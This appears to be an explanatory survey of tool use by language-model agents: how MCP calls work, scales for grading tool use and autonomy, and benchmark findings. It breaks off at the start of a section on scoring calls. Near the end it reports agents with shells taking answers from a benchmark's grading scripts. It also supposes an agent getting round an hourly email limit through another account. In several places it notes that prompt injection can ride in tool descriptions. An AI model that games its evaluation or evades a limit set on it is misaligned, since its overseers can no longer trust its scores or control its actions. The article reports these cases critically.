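# Tool use by language-model agents: grading it from writing commands to building tools, and what it does to risk

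## How a model's text becomes an action

In tool use, a language model's output triggers an action outside the model, such as a web search, a database query, a payment or a program running on someone's computer. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a language model "cannot act; it can only produce text". A person or another program must read that text and carry out the action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Since about 2023, developers have trained models to write requests for named functions with the arguments filled in, and have built software that carries out those requests.

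A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can use by writing a *tool call*, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The *harness* (some writers say scaffolding) is the software that reads the calls, runs them and returns the results. A model and a harness working in a loop towards a goal make an *agent*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM is short for large language model. The harness also assembles the prompt, tracks the task's progress, and must shorten the history when a long job outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once.

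The difference between writing a command and running it determines who can stop a mistake in the text before it affects the world. This section therefore goes through one simple example in detail, a command that counts files, even though the difference seems minor in that case.

### One question, three arrangements

Suppose Ana wants to know how many files in her reports folder are more than a year old. She types the question into a chat window, and the model, which has no access to her disk, writes a line for the shell, the text window through which people give a computer commands:

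```
find /home/ana/reports -type f -mtime +365 | wc -l
```

The `find` part lists every file that nobody has modified for more than 365 days, and `wc -l` counts the lines of the list. Nobody has run the command yet. Ana copies the line, pastes it, presses Enter and reads, say, 212. The model never gets that number unless she types it into the chat. Ana is also the only safeguard, and her ability to catch a mistake depends on how well she knows the shell. If the last part of the line were replaced with `-delete`, the command would erase the 212 files. She might also want to know that the command searches subfolders and uses the date a file was last changed, not the date it was created.

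If the model has a harness with a shell tool, it writes the same line as a tool call. The harness recognises the call, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes "212 files". *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, gives this loop in about ten lines of code. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. If the reply contains tool calls, the harness executes each one, appends the results and repeats the loop. If it contains none, the harness shows the reply to the user and stops. Lambert's version has no other stopping condition, so a developer who wants to limit the number of rounds has to add that limit.

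An agent can use the output returned to the model to correct its mistakes, but this return path is easy to build badly. Suppose the folder's real name is `Reports`, with a capital R. On Ana's machine, `find` then prints the error "No such file or directory", while `wc` counts zero lines and prints 0. Programs send errors and ordinary output through separate channels. If the harness passes on both, the model can detect the problem, look up the right name and try again, a cycle that van Duijn and colleagues call observe-reflect-retry. If the harness passes on only the ordinary output, the model receives only the 0 and will probably tell Ana that she has no old files.

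For the last arrangement, take away the shell and let the agent call a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs use it to offer tools to agents in a uniform format; a program that does so is an *MCP server*. Somebody has written a server for files, and it describes one of its tools like this:

```json
{
  "name": "count_files",
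  "description": "Count the files in a folder, if wanted only old ones",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": { "type": "string" },
      "min_age_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  }
}
```

This tool is imaginary, but the format follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that governs tools. The `description` is ordinary prose for the model to read. The `inputSchema` is for software: it uses JSON Schema, a standard way of stating what shape a piece of data must have, so that a program can reject a call in which the age is a word or the folder is missing. When the model's text picks this tool, the harness sends the server a message:

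```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "count_files",
    "arguments": { "folder": "/home/ana/reports", "min_age_days": 365 }
  }
}
```

The server does the counting and replies under the same number:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "212 files" }],
    "isError": false
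  }
}
```

Ana reads the same answer as before, but the agent had far fewer other actions available. The `count_files` tool only counts files, while a shell can also delete them, email them to a stranger or install a program. An agent's *action space*, the set of things it can do in the world, depends on its tools and permissions, and here the tool alone reduces it to almost nothing. But the tool's author set that limit. An MCP server can also offer a tool that runs any command the model writes, and `execute_sql`, one of the specification's own examples, accepts any database query.

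### The steps of an MCP exchange

In MCP, the *host* is the application that contains the model and the harness. For each server, the host runs one *client*, a small component that exchanges messages with that server. A server on the same machine usually communicates through its standard input and output ("stdio"), and a remote server uses HTTP, the protocol of the web. The messages follow JSON-RPC, an older convention for asking another program to run a function. A request carries a method name and a number, and the response repeats the number.

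In versions of the protocol before July 2026, the client opened with an `initialize` message, the two sides exchanged lists of what they supported, and a remote server could issue a session number that every later request had to carry. The session number tied the client to the machine that had issued it, which was awkward for services running on dozens of machines. The current version removes both the opening exchange and the session, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field named `_meta`, which the samples above omit. A client can choose to send `server/discover` to learn beforehand what a server supports, and every server must answer that request.

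The client then sends `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions and how long the client may keep them before fetching them again. The list can change over time. It can also depend on the credentials sent with the request, so that a user who may only read files gets a shorter list than one who may write them. The harness puts the definitions into the model's prompt, and the model can then produce calls that match them.

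Before the harness passes a call on, it can show the call to the user and wait for approval. The server must check the inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean its outputs. A successful call returns a result like the one above. A malformed request or a call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which, according to the specification, a model can seldom fix. A failure inside the tool produces an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a sentence of explanation, which clients should pass to the model. In the specification's example, a booking fails because the departure date is in the past, and the message includes today's date, so the model has enough information to correct the request. The server would report the misspelt folder name the same way, with no risk of a stray 0, provided its developer wrote the error handling properly.

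A server can also reply that it first needs input from a person, such as a user name or a yes to "Delete 3 files?". The client collects the answer and resends the entire call with the answer attached. A server may ask only while it is handling a request, so that users don't get prompts unconnected to any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers' notes on the draft. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask for confirmation before its tools run a query that would delete data, according to a statement in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

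With sessions gone, a server that has to keep information between calls gives the model a label for it. A shop's server might return a basket number, which the model repeats each time it adds an item. The maintainers prefer this to hidden sessions because the model can carry a label from one tool to another and reason about it. But a string in the model's text now stands for a basket, an open browser or a half-finished database transaction, so the specification advises servers that can identify their callers to check on every call whether the caller may use the label.

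### Who decides, who holds the credentials, what stays on record

| | A person pastes the command | A harness runs the command | The agent calls an MCP tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person, every time | The harness's settings: ask always, sometimes or never | The host's settings; the specification recommends that a person can refuse |
| Whose credentials | The person's own login | The account under which the harness runs | Local server: keys stored on the machine. Remote server: usually a token for that server alone |
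| Does the outcome reach the model? | Only if the person copies it back | Yes, as far as the harness passes it on | Yes, and failures carry an error mark |
| Steps without a person | None | As many as the loop allows | As many as the loop allows, unless the server asks a question |
| Record | Chat and shell history, in separate places | Call and output together, if the developer saves them | The same, and often a log on the server's side |

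The top row has less to do with technology than it seems. Under the specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, and in standards documents the capitalized word marks a recommendation, weaker than "MUST". The same page leaves the choice of user interface to the host. By changing a setting, Ana can switch a harness from asking her before each command to never asking, with the same model and tools. An agent's *autonomy* is how far it proceeds without a person deciding or approving, and it can increase while the action space stays the same.

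Products have moved in that direction. Weber compared 22 commercial and academic systems by where the user steps in and how many times a task invokes the model. (Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools.) In plain chats, the user checks each answer, and each task invokes the model once. In products sold as copilots, the user sees the result of each action and can keep or change it, and a task typically invokes the model twice. With coding agents, the user sees only the final result, and the number of invocations is unbounded. Weber also found that vendors' switch from the label "copilot" to "agent" coincides with this change in how the products are built. A single researcher sorted the systems, largely from vendors' own descriptions, so the comparison shows that the types exist but not how common each one is.

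The pasted command and the harness can both do everything that the account they run under is allowed to do. Ana's command has that access only for the second after she presses Enter, while the harness has it for as long as it runs, for every line the model writes. Developers can give the harness an account with less access, or a sealed-off copy of the machine. This is a matter of *permission*, which is what an agent may do, as distinct from what it is able to do. The model itself doesn't need to hold a password in either case. Weber places the credentials in the surrounding system, together with the tools' code.

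Each way of turning text into action leaves a different record. When Ana pastes a command, the chat keeps the model's suggestion and the shell history keeps what she ran, which she may have edited, but nothing links the two. A harness can store each call with its output, but a command may start a script whose steps don't appear in the transcript. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit. For remote calls, its July 2026 version also puts the names of the operation and the tool in the message header, so a company's gateway can count or block calls without opening the contents. It also standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace, so an engineer can follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacted next. All of this depends on someone having turned logging on.

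### What a shared protocol adds, and what it leaves out

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an application to use a service wrote a connector for that pair, so linking ten applications to fifty services could take 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 60 pieces of software. An agent can also query an unfamiliar server and get a list of what it offers in a format the agent can use, so the host's developer does not need to know about `count_files` in advance.

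The protocol also standardizes how clients get access to remote servers, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes. It builds on OAuth, the family of standards behind the web pages where you allow one program to use your account at another. The client first sends a request with no credentials. The server rejects it and points to a document that names its authorization server, the login service that verifies users. The client opens a browser page there, Ana logs in and approves, and after a further exchange the client receives an access token, a string that works as a temporary key. The model takes no part in this process. The token works for only one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass Ana's token to another service.

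A token also has scopes, such as `files:read`. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server rejects the request because the token lacks `files:write`, and the client should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. An agent's permissions can therefore widen in the middle of a task, and Ana may not read the second approval page as carefully as the first. The scheme is optional, and local servers are not supposed to use it. They take their credentials from the environment they run in, which in practice is often a key in a settings file.

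Two agents on the same MCP server can perform very differently, because the protocol does not supply skill in using tools. A definition gives the model a tool's name, such as `count_files`, and the arguments it takes. The model learns through training when to call the tool, how to fill in the folder correctly and how to interpret the reply. Lambert describes how developers first train the model on examples of complete tool-using conversations, most of them synthetic because human-written ones are expensive. They then train it on comparisons between better and worse conversations, which can teach it when to call a tool and when simply to answer. For long tasks they use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through a whole task with real tools and receives a single score at the end. During training they usually exclude the tools' outputs from what the model learns to predict, so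 that it learns to write calls without learning to invent results.

Tool definitions in the common format also take up room in the prompt whether or not the task needs them, and for a while a fair number of developers preferred to give their agents a plain shell. Hiraoku (2026) explains why in *MCPはなぜ復権したのか*, a Japanese developer's essay on MCP's return to favour. An agent with a shell can read a command's help text when it needs it, chain commands together, and trim a long output before any of it reaches the model. Many early MCP set-ups put every definition and every full search result into the prompt. Hosts now load definitions on demand and filter results with code outside the model, and Hiraoku attributes MCP's return to those changes and to the simpler connections introduced in July 2026. The earlier preference for a shell also matters for risk, because the shell gave agents the widest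 action space.

MCP also does not establish that a provider is honest. Authorization shows the server on whose behalf the client is acting, but it gives the client no evidence of the provider's intentions. The provider writes each tool's description, and the harness places that text directly in the model's prompt, so it can carry a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent mistakes for its user's). Providers can also attach annotations about how a tool behaves, which the specification requires clients to distrust unless they already trust the server. That rule is sound, but whoever chose the server must still decide whether to trust it. The maintainers also regard security as unfinished. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) includes agent identity and security fit for large companies in its list of priorities.

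### From Toolformer to the July 2026 revision

Lambert traces the idea of a neural network that operates other programs to about 2015, and by 2021 a research model, WebGPT, was browsing the web to answer questions. In 2023, Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a translation system and two search engines, among other tools, and Gorilla was trained on 1,645 programming interfaces. That same year OpenAI added function calling to its developer interface, in a format that worked only with that interface. In the summer of 2024 David Soria Parra proposed an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, and Anthropic released it as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. The first version already had `tools/list` and `tools/call` (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 version added remote servers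 and the first authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the June version let servers request information from users and return structured results. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. The fifth and current version, dated 28 July 2026, dropped the opening handshake and sessions and tightened the authorization rules. An agent may deal with dozens of servers and their separate login services, and a dishonest login service could trick a client into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it, and may not reuse one login service's credentials with another. The maintainers also began to phase out the original registration method, in which a client registered itself with every login service it met, in favour of a public document that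 describes the client and that any login service can fetch. By late November 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a month one year earlier. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, after which the maintainers intend to publish two a year, according to Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

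## Ways of grading tool use

People use the phrase "tool use" both for Ana's pasted command and for an agent that works across dozens of MCP servers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, point out that writers use terms such as tool calling, workflow execution and orchestration loosely, although the terms refer to different levels of capability. A scale of five levels separates them:

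1. *Command generation*: the model writes a command or script, and a person decides whether to run it.
2. *Executed calls*: a harness runs the model's calls to a small fixed set of tools and feeds back the results.
3. *Calls through a standard protocol*: the agent finds and calls tools from many providers through a shared protocol such as MCP.
4. *Composition*: the agent combines many tools in a plan or program of its own and recovers from errors.
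5. *Self-built tooling*: the agent writes a new tool, tests it, keeps it and uses it again.

The scale is an ordering drawn from the literature. It is not a standard, and neither are the published scales it resembles.

### One task at all five levels

Suppose Ana handles billing for a small company. On 5 December she asks for help with a monthly chore, finding last month's failed payments and notifying the customers.

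At level 1 the model drafts an email and writes a database query:

```sql
SELECT customer_id, amount, failed_at
FROM payments
WHERE status = 'failed'
  AND failed_at >= '2026-11-01'
  AND failed_at <  '2026-12-01';
```

The system only displays this text. The model can't see the database, so it has to guess the names of the table and its columns. A wrong guess only produces an error, but a query that runs and lists the wrong people does more damage. Payment companies often retry a declined card, and this query also finds customers whose second attempt succeeded. Ana will notice only if she knows how the database records retries. Otherwise she will send payment demands to people who have paid.

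At level 2 the harness offers two tools, `list_payments` and `send_email`. The model writes a `list_payments` call with the month and status, the harness runs it and returns the rows, and the model then writes one `send_email` call per customer. Now the loop itself can fail. If 61 payments failed but the tool returns at most 50 rows at a time, and the model never asks for the next page, eleven customers get no email. If the email service sends a message but the confirmation is lost, the model may send the message again. A sent email can't be recalled, so a careful developer has the harness show Ana the list before sending any.

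At level 3, the company takes card payments through one provider and direct debits through a bank. Both offer MCP servers, as does the email service. The host fetches the lists of tools and manages the logins, and the model chooses among perhaps forty tools that nobody at Ana's company wrote. The card provider might label an unsuccessful payment "failed" while the bank labels it "returned", so a search for "failed" would miss every unsuccessful direct debit. The agent also reads more text written by people outside the company. Both the tools' descriptions and the notes that customers attach to payments can carry prompt injections.

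At level 4, the agent writes a program that collects the failures from both providers, drops everyone who has paid since, merges three failed attempts by one customer into one message and records who has received it. When the email service rejects the 31st message because of an hourly limit, the agent waits and resumes from that message. The harness has to give the agent somewhere to run the program and enough time to finish. The agent may well catch the retry problem from level 1, but a mistake in the program affects every customer at once. If the program matches customers to payments by the wrong column, each customer receives someone else's bill. Error recovery adds another risk, because the agent might get around the hourly limit by sending the remaining messages from another account it can reach.

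At level 5 the agent saves the program as a tool named `notify_failed_payments`, tests it on October's data and calls it by name from then on. The harness has to store the code and load it for later tasks. Suppose the code finds the previous month by subtracting 1 from the current month's number. It passes the October test and works in December. On 1 January, when nobody is reading the code any more, it looks for payments from month 0, finds none and reports that no payments failed.

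### Published scales with similar steps

The closest published match is in *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in fields such as finance, medicine and manufacturing. L1 covers fixed calls, where the model writes code and an interpreter always runs it. At L2 the model selects tools from a set, as Toolformer did. L3 agents chain tools together and correct failed calls, L4 agents share tools in a team, and L5 agents create tools. The survey's landmark for L5 is CREATOR, a 2023 framework in which a model detects that it lacks a tool for a problem and writes one. The survey has no level for a model that only writes a command for a person. Because L4 requires a team, a single agent can skip it and still build tools.

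Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of a program the model controls, and they give a line of code for each level. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model picks a branch of the program, then picks a function and its arguments, then decides whether the program continues. At the top level, it creates new code and runs it. They argue that risk to people rises with each level and that nobody should build agents at the top one. Their table would place any agent that runs its own code at the top level, even inside a sealed test machine. Their text limits that level to code "beyond predefined constraints", which adds a criterion about permission to a scale otherwise based on control of the program's flow.

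Two scales come from computer security. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, puts command generation at level 2 of a scale from 0 to 5. At that level, a system such as PentestGPT suggests an attack plan and writes code, and a human executes it. *COAST*, from the security-testing firm Securify, runs from CL0 to CL5. At CL3 a system decides for itself how to use the tools it is given. At CL4 it can also write new tools that act on the target's computers. CL5 differs from CL4 only in that the system needs no approval even for high-impact actions.

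The scales line up roughly like this:

| Level | Tang and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | Securify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Command generation | No step | Simple processor | Level 2 | No step |
| 2. Executed calls | L1 and L2 | Tool call | No exact match | CL3 |
| 3. Standard protocol | No step | No step | No step | No step |
| 4. Composition | L3 | Multi-step agent | Levels 3 and 4 | CL3 |
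| 5. Self-built tooling | L5 | Fully autonomous agent | No step | CL4 |

None of the four has a step for a shared protocol, which is a first sign that level 3 differs in kind from the levels next to it.

Other papers use different scales. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) bases its five levels on an analysis of failed runs and puts all tool use at level 1. Planning, adapting to failure, keeping track of the current situation and common sense come above it, so an agent that composes tools well is already past the "tool use" level. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) has a scale that runs from tools that assist a factory's operators to agents that improve their own skills. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows its six levels from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, and grades by whether the human or the agent is in charge.

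The same level number means different things on different scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several scales, on which "level 3" can mean a car that drives itself with a human as fallback, a model that chooses one action from a list a human wrote, or an agent that completes tasks of up to a few hours. A vendor who advertises a level 3 agent without naming the scale tells the buyer very little.

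### Sorting the tools: the NIST workshop

A different approach is to classify the tools and leave the agent's skill aside. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought about 140 experts together in January 2025 to discuss a common vocabulary. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) lists seven approaches that they raised, which are easiest to follow with a single tool such as Ana's `send_email`:

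- Function: what the tool enables, in this case a message to a customer.
- Access pattern: whether it reaches outside resources, and whether it can change things or only read them.
- Risk: how severe the possible harm is, whether its effects linger and whether anyone can reverse them.
- Reliability: whether the tool works, and whether a given model uses it consistently.
- Modality: whether the agent operates it through text, images, robot commands or something else.
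- Monitoring: what logs or other traces its use leaves behind.
- Autonomy: how much discretion the agent has to use it without the user.

Several of these approaches depend on more than the tool. Emailing 61 customers carries different risks from emailing a test address, though the tool is the same. The workshop participants did not settle on one approach, and some suggested combining several.

NIST then worked two of the approaches into tables. The table of functions divides tools by purpose:

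| Purpose | Types of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal database, internet search, voice |
| Reasoning | Planning, analysis, resource management | Path-finding models, calculators, memory |
| Action | Authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, contact with humans, contact with other agents | Logins, website clicks, code interpreters, calendars, robotic arms, phone calls, sub-agents |

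Ana's task involves all three purposes, since the agent reads the payments, works out who still owes money and sends the emails. The categories overlap a little because an email to a customer could count as a software extension or as contact with a human. A developer can use the table as an inventory to tell customers what kinds of action are available to an agent and which ones the developer has restricted.

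The table of constraints combines what a tool may change with how far its surroundings deserve trust:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up passages in a chosen set of documents | Using one application's interface | A coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research on the open web | Operating a browser | Operating a whole computer |

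An agent that only lists failed payments belongs at the top left. With `send_email` it moves one cell to the right. If Ana later lets it read the customers' replies, it drops to the bottom row because anyone can email it, even though the model hasn't changed. The table doesn't account for skill, so a clumsy agent and an expert one with the same access share a cell. Trusted and untrusted data are also hard to separate in practice. For example, the payments database belongs to the company, but customers wrote the notes in it. NIST invites users of the table to add finer grades of trust and of write access.

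### Autonomy by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades an agent by what is left for its user to do. Each of the five levels is named after the user's role, and a user could take any of these roles with the same model and tools.

As an *operator* (level 1), she plans the work herself and asks the agent for a query or a draft. As a *collaborator* (level 2), she divides the work with the agent, perhaps writing the email while it compiles the list, and either can hand a task to the other. As a *consultant* (level 3), she lets the agent plan and do the work and gives advice when it asks, for instance about which customers need a gentler message. As an *approver* (level 4), she hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires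 her consent. As an *observer* (level 5), she can read the log and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision for the developer, separate from both capability and agency. By agency they mean the capacity to act, which grows with an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

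In a proposed test called an assisted evaluation, the tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the pass mark. The least help it needs determines its level. This makes the level depend on the agent's capability as well as its developer's choices. A weak agent fails the first round because it can't do the work, while a strong agent that must wait for approval fails because nobody approves anything. With a little help both might pass and receive the same level, although only the strong agent needed help because of a choice by its developer. The tester would have to read the logs to tell them apart.

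### Scoring capability apart from permission

ExxonMobil, the oil company, uses two scores, one for what an agent can do and one for what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still has to ask first. The capability levels run from C1 to C5. A C1 model returns a result when called, a C3 agent plans and calls tools to complete a defined task, a C4 agent works out the steps from a goal, and a C5 agent could run an entire operation. The allowed levels run from A1 to A5. At A1, a person starts each bounded task. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it acts under supervision, and its steps need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard. At A4, it pursues a goal within preset limits without anyone approving its steps. At A5, people set only the policies.

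Reviewers score the capability first. That score limits the allowed level, so a C4 agent can receive A4 at most. They then judge whether the risk at an allowed level is acceptable, considering whether people can undo the agent's actions and who would be accountable for a failure. If the risk is too high, they go down a level and judge again. If it is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

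Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They score it C4 because it can locate a gap, read the job logs to find the cause and start a job that fills in the missing data. It runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. Each of its component agents would score only C3 by itself, and the planning that earns a C4 appears when they work together. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It scores C3 and runs at A2, so it only advises, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well and there is often no independent record to check the agent's answer against. The paper explains both decisions clearly but gives no figures on errors or accidents, so it shows that a company can apply the method but not that the method prevents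 harm.

Securify draws the same distinction between a tool's capability level, which is fixed, and the operational level at which a team runs it. A client can cap the operational level for each phase of a security test, for example allowing the tool more independence when it collects public information than when it logs in to a live system. An agent can also score low on capability and high on independence, since a very limited agent, such as Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, may safely run unattended.

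### Where the single ladder breaks

Xu and colleagues describe tool use in a notation that exposes a weakness of the five levels. At each step the agent chooses an action

a ∈ (D × U) ∪ {Finish(y)}

which means that it either calls a tool from its inventory D with valid arguments from U, or stops and gives the answer y. A policy, π, determines how likely it is to choose each action given everything so far. An execution function, Exec, takes the call and the current state of the world and returns feedback and a new state.

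Each of the five levels concerns a different part of this description. At level 1 a person performs Exec, and at level 2 software does. Level 3 changes how D gets filled. Level 4 concerns π, the quality of choices over a long series of steps. At level 5 the agent itself adds members to D. No single quantity rises from one level to the next, and a model at level 1 can write a program as intricate as one written by a model at level 4. Levels 4 and 5 mostly describe skill, levels 2 and 3 describe connections, and level 1 differs from the rest in that a person runs the commands.

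Experiments support this for the step to a protocol. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave models the same set of actions as MCP tools and as typed commands, and ran both through the same software. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 20.1 points with MCP and 56.7 with typed commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with typed commands in a simulated web shop. Neither form did consistently better across the six models and three environments, whereas MCP should have won regularly if a protocol were a step up in skill. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, the two forms used. In thirteen matched pairs of runs, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as much input as the command line, with a median ratio of 0.93. That spread is too wide, across too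 few pairs, to establish an advantage for either.

The ladder also places an agent with forty MCP servers above one with a plain shell, though in office work the agent with the shell often completes more tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests. The models completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks with an MCP server of 83 specialised tools, and between 73.6% and 79.1% with a terminal from which they could send commands directly to the platform. One MCP agent that was asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket.

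This result applies to narrow tools rather than to all MCP servers, which can also offer general tools. The researchers used popular open-source servers without adding the tools they lacked. On another platform, whose server had only seven general tools for creating, reading, changing and deleting records, the MCP agents came much closer to the terminal agents. Because a few general tools can do the work of many narrow ones, the number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found between 0 and 37 tools in the coding agents it examined, although they covered similar categories of ability.

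Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared five sets of tools on two collections of office tasks, using the models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. (Bash is a common shell.) Agents with only a shell beat agents with only specialised tools by 21.8 to 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and by 4.8 to 7.4 points on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. Mak and colleagues also gave the shell agents a permanent folder and encouraged them to build tools and reuse them in later tasks. The agents did so, which moved them up a step to the top of the five-level scale, but their scores did not detectably improve.

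A shell also gives agents more ways to cheat. While preparing the experiment, Mak and colleagues caught agents with shells taking answers from the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository, and reading the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. They blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported. They recommend a shell where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs limited to an approved list of tools where security rules require such a list.

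An agent may also be able to build tools but not be allowed to use them. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated world with more than 120 standard tools, agents can write new ones, but they have to propose each tool through the world's system of government, and it becomes available only after approval. For the standard tools, the software checks the conditions for use and blocks any call that fails them, whatever the agent has argued. An agent there can therefore reach level 5 in skill and still be unable to use its newest tool. By contrast, Ana's level 2 agent can't write a program, but with one extra tool that issues refunds, it can give away the company's money.

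### What a single ordering is good for

A ladder is still useful despite these objections. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to assess agents, and that people apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. This is a practical reason to have only a few levels, with plain names. For example, if a contract for a security test permits "automated tools", it is unclear whether the tools may write new attack code. A clause that limits them to CL3 or below would make this clear.

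Setting a threshold also requires ranked levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. If the agent gained a tool that can edit a database, its certificate would have to be renewed. Laws and company risk frameworks use tiers for much the same reason.

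Limits on harm have to be based on what an agent may access, which its level does not measure. A rule that applied from level 5 upward would catch an agent that writes tools on a sealed test machine but miss a level 2 agent that can issue refunds. Securify notes that on its own scale, a person who runs a destructive command by hand is at CL0, though the result may still be a catastrophe. The five levels are more useful for choosing precautions. Level 2 calls for deciding which actions need approval, level 3 for checking who wrote the tools, and level 5 for having someone review saved code before it runs again.

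### A profile in four parts

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, take the idea of separate scores furthest. They grade agents on five dimensions, with autonomy as one and tool use as only a component of another, interaction with the environment. For tool use alone, four entries are enough to keep the ladder's meanings apart:

- *Skill* is how well the agent chooses, combines and builds tools.
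- *Reach* is the set of systems and data that its tools can technically affect.
- *Permission* is which of those actions the rules and accounts allow.
- *Autonomy* is which permitted actions go ahead without a person.

An entry for skill should name the test used to measure it. One measure that Lassiter and Bent describe, the Tool Dexterity Index, adds 1 point when an agent uses the best tool, subtracts 1 when it misuses a tool and half a point when it ignores a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used the best tool seven times out of ten, misused a tool once and ignored a better one twice would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10, or 0.5.

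The profile below covers Mak and colleagues' tool-building agent and ExxonMobil's agent for repairing drilling data. One agent's skill entry is based on a benchmark score and the other's on the owner's judgement, so the entries don't show which agent is better.

| | Tool-building agent (Mak and colleagues) | Data-repair agent (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Builds and reuses tools; scored 67.1% on TheAgentCompany with Opus 4.8 | Plans and carries out repairs in several steps; its owner scores it C4 |
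| Reach | Any shell command in a simulated company | A live data platform: catalogues, job logs and repair jobs |
| Permission | Nearly everything inside the simulation; no access to the benchmark's public repository | Repair jobs, which run under the identity of the user who asked |
| Autonomy | Works alone until the task ends | A person approves consequential actions and can step in |
| Five-level scale | Level 5 | Level 4 |

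The level 5 agent has more freedom, but its worst mistake ruins a benchmark run, while the level 4 agent could corrupt data that a company uses to monitor its drilling. Zheng and colleagues say that ExxonMobil could also run the data-repair agent at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. This would change the agent's permission and autonomy entries, but not its skill or its place on the five-level scale.

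## Benchmarks of calling existing tools

A skill entry in an agent's profile is only as reliable as the test behind it. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Early benchmarks checked whether a call had valid syntax and the right arguments, while newer ones check whether the agent finished the job (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, 2026). All the benchmarks below give the agent tools that somebody else built. Tests of models that build their own tools form a separate group.

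### How to score a tool call

Suppose a benchmark borrows Ana's billing job and asks for the payments that failed in November. Its author has written down a reference answer:

```
list_payments(month="2026-11", status="failed")
```

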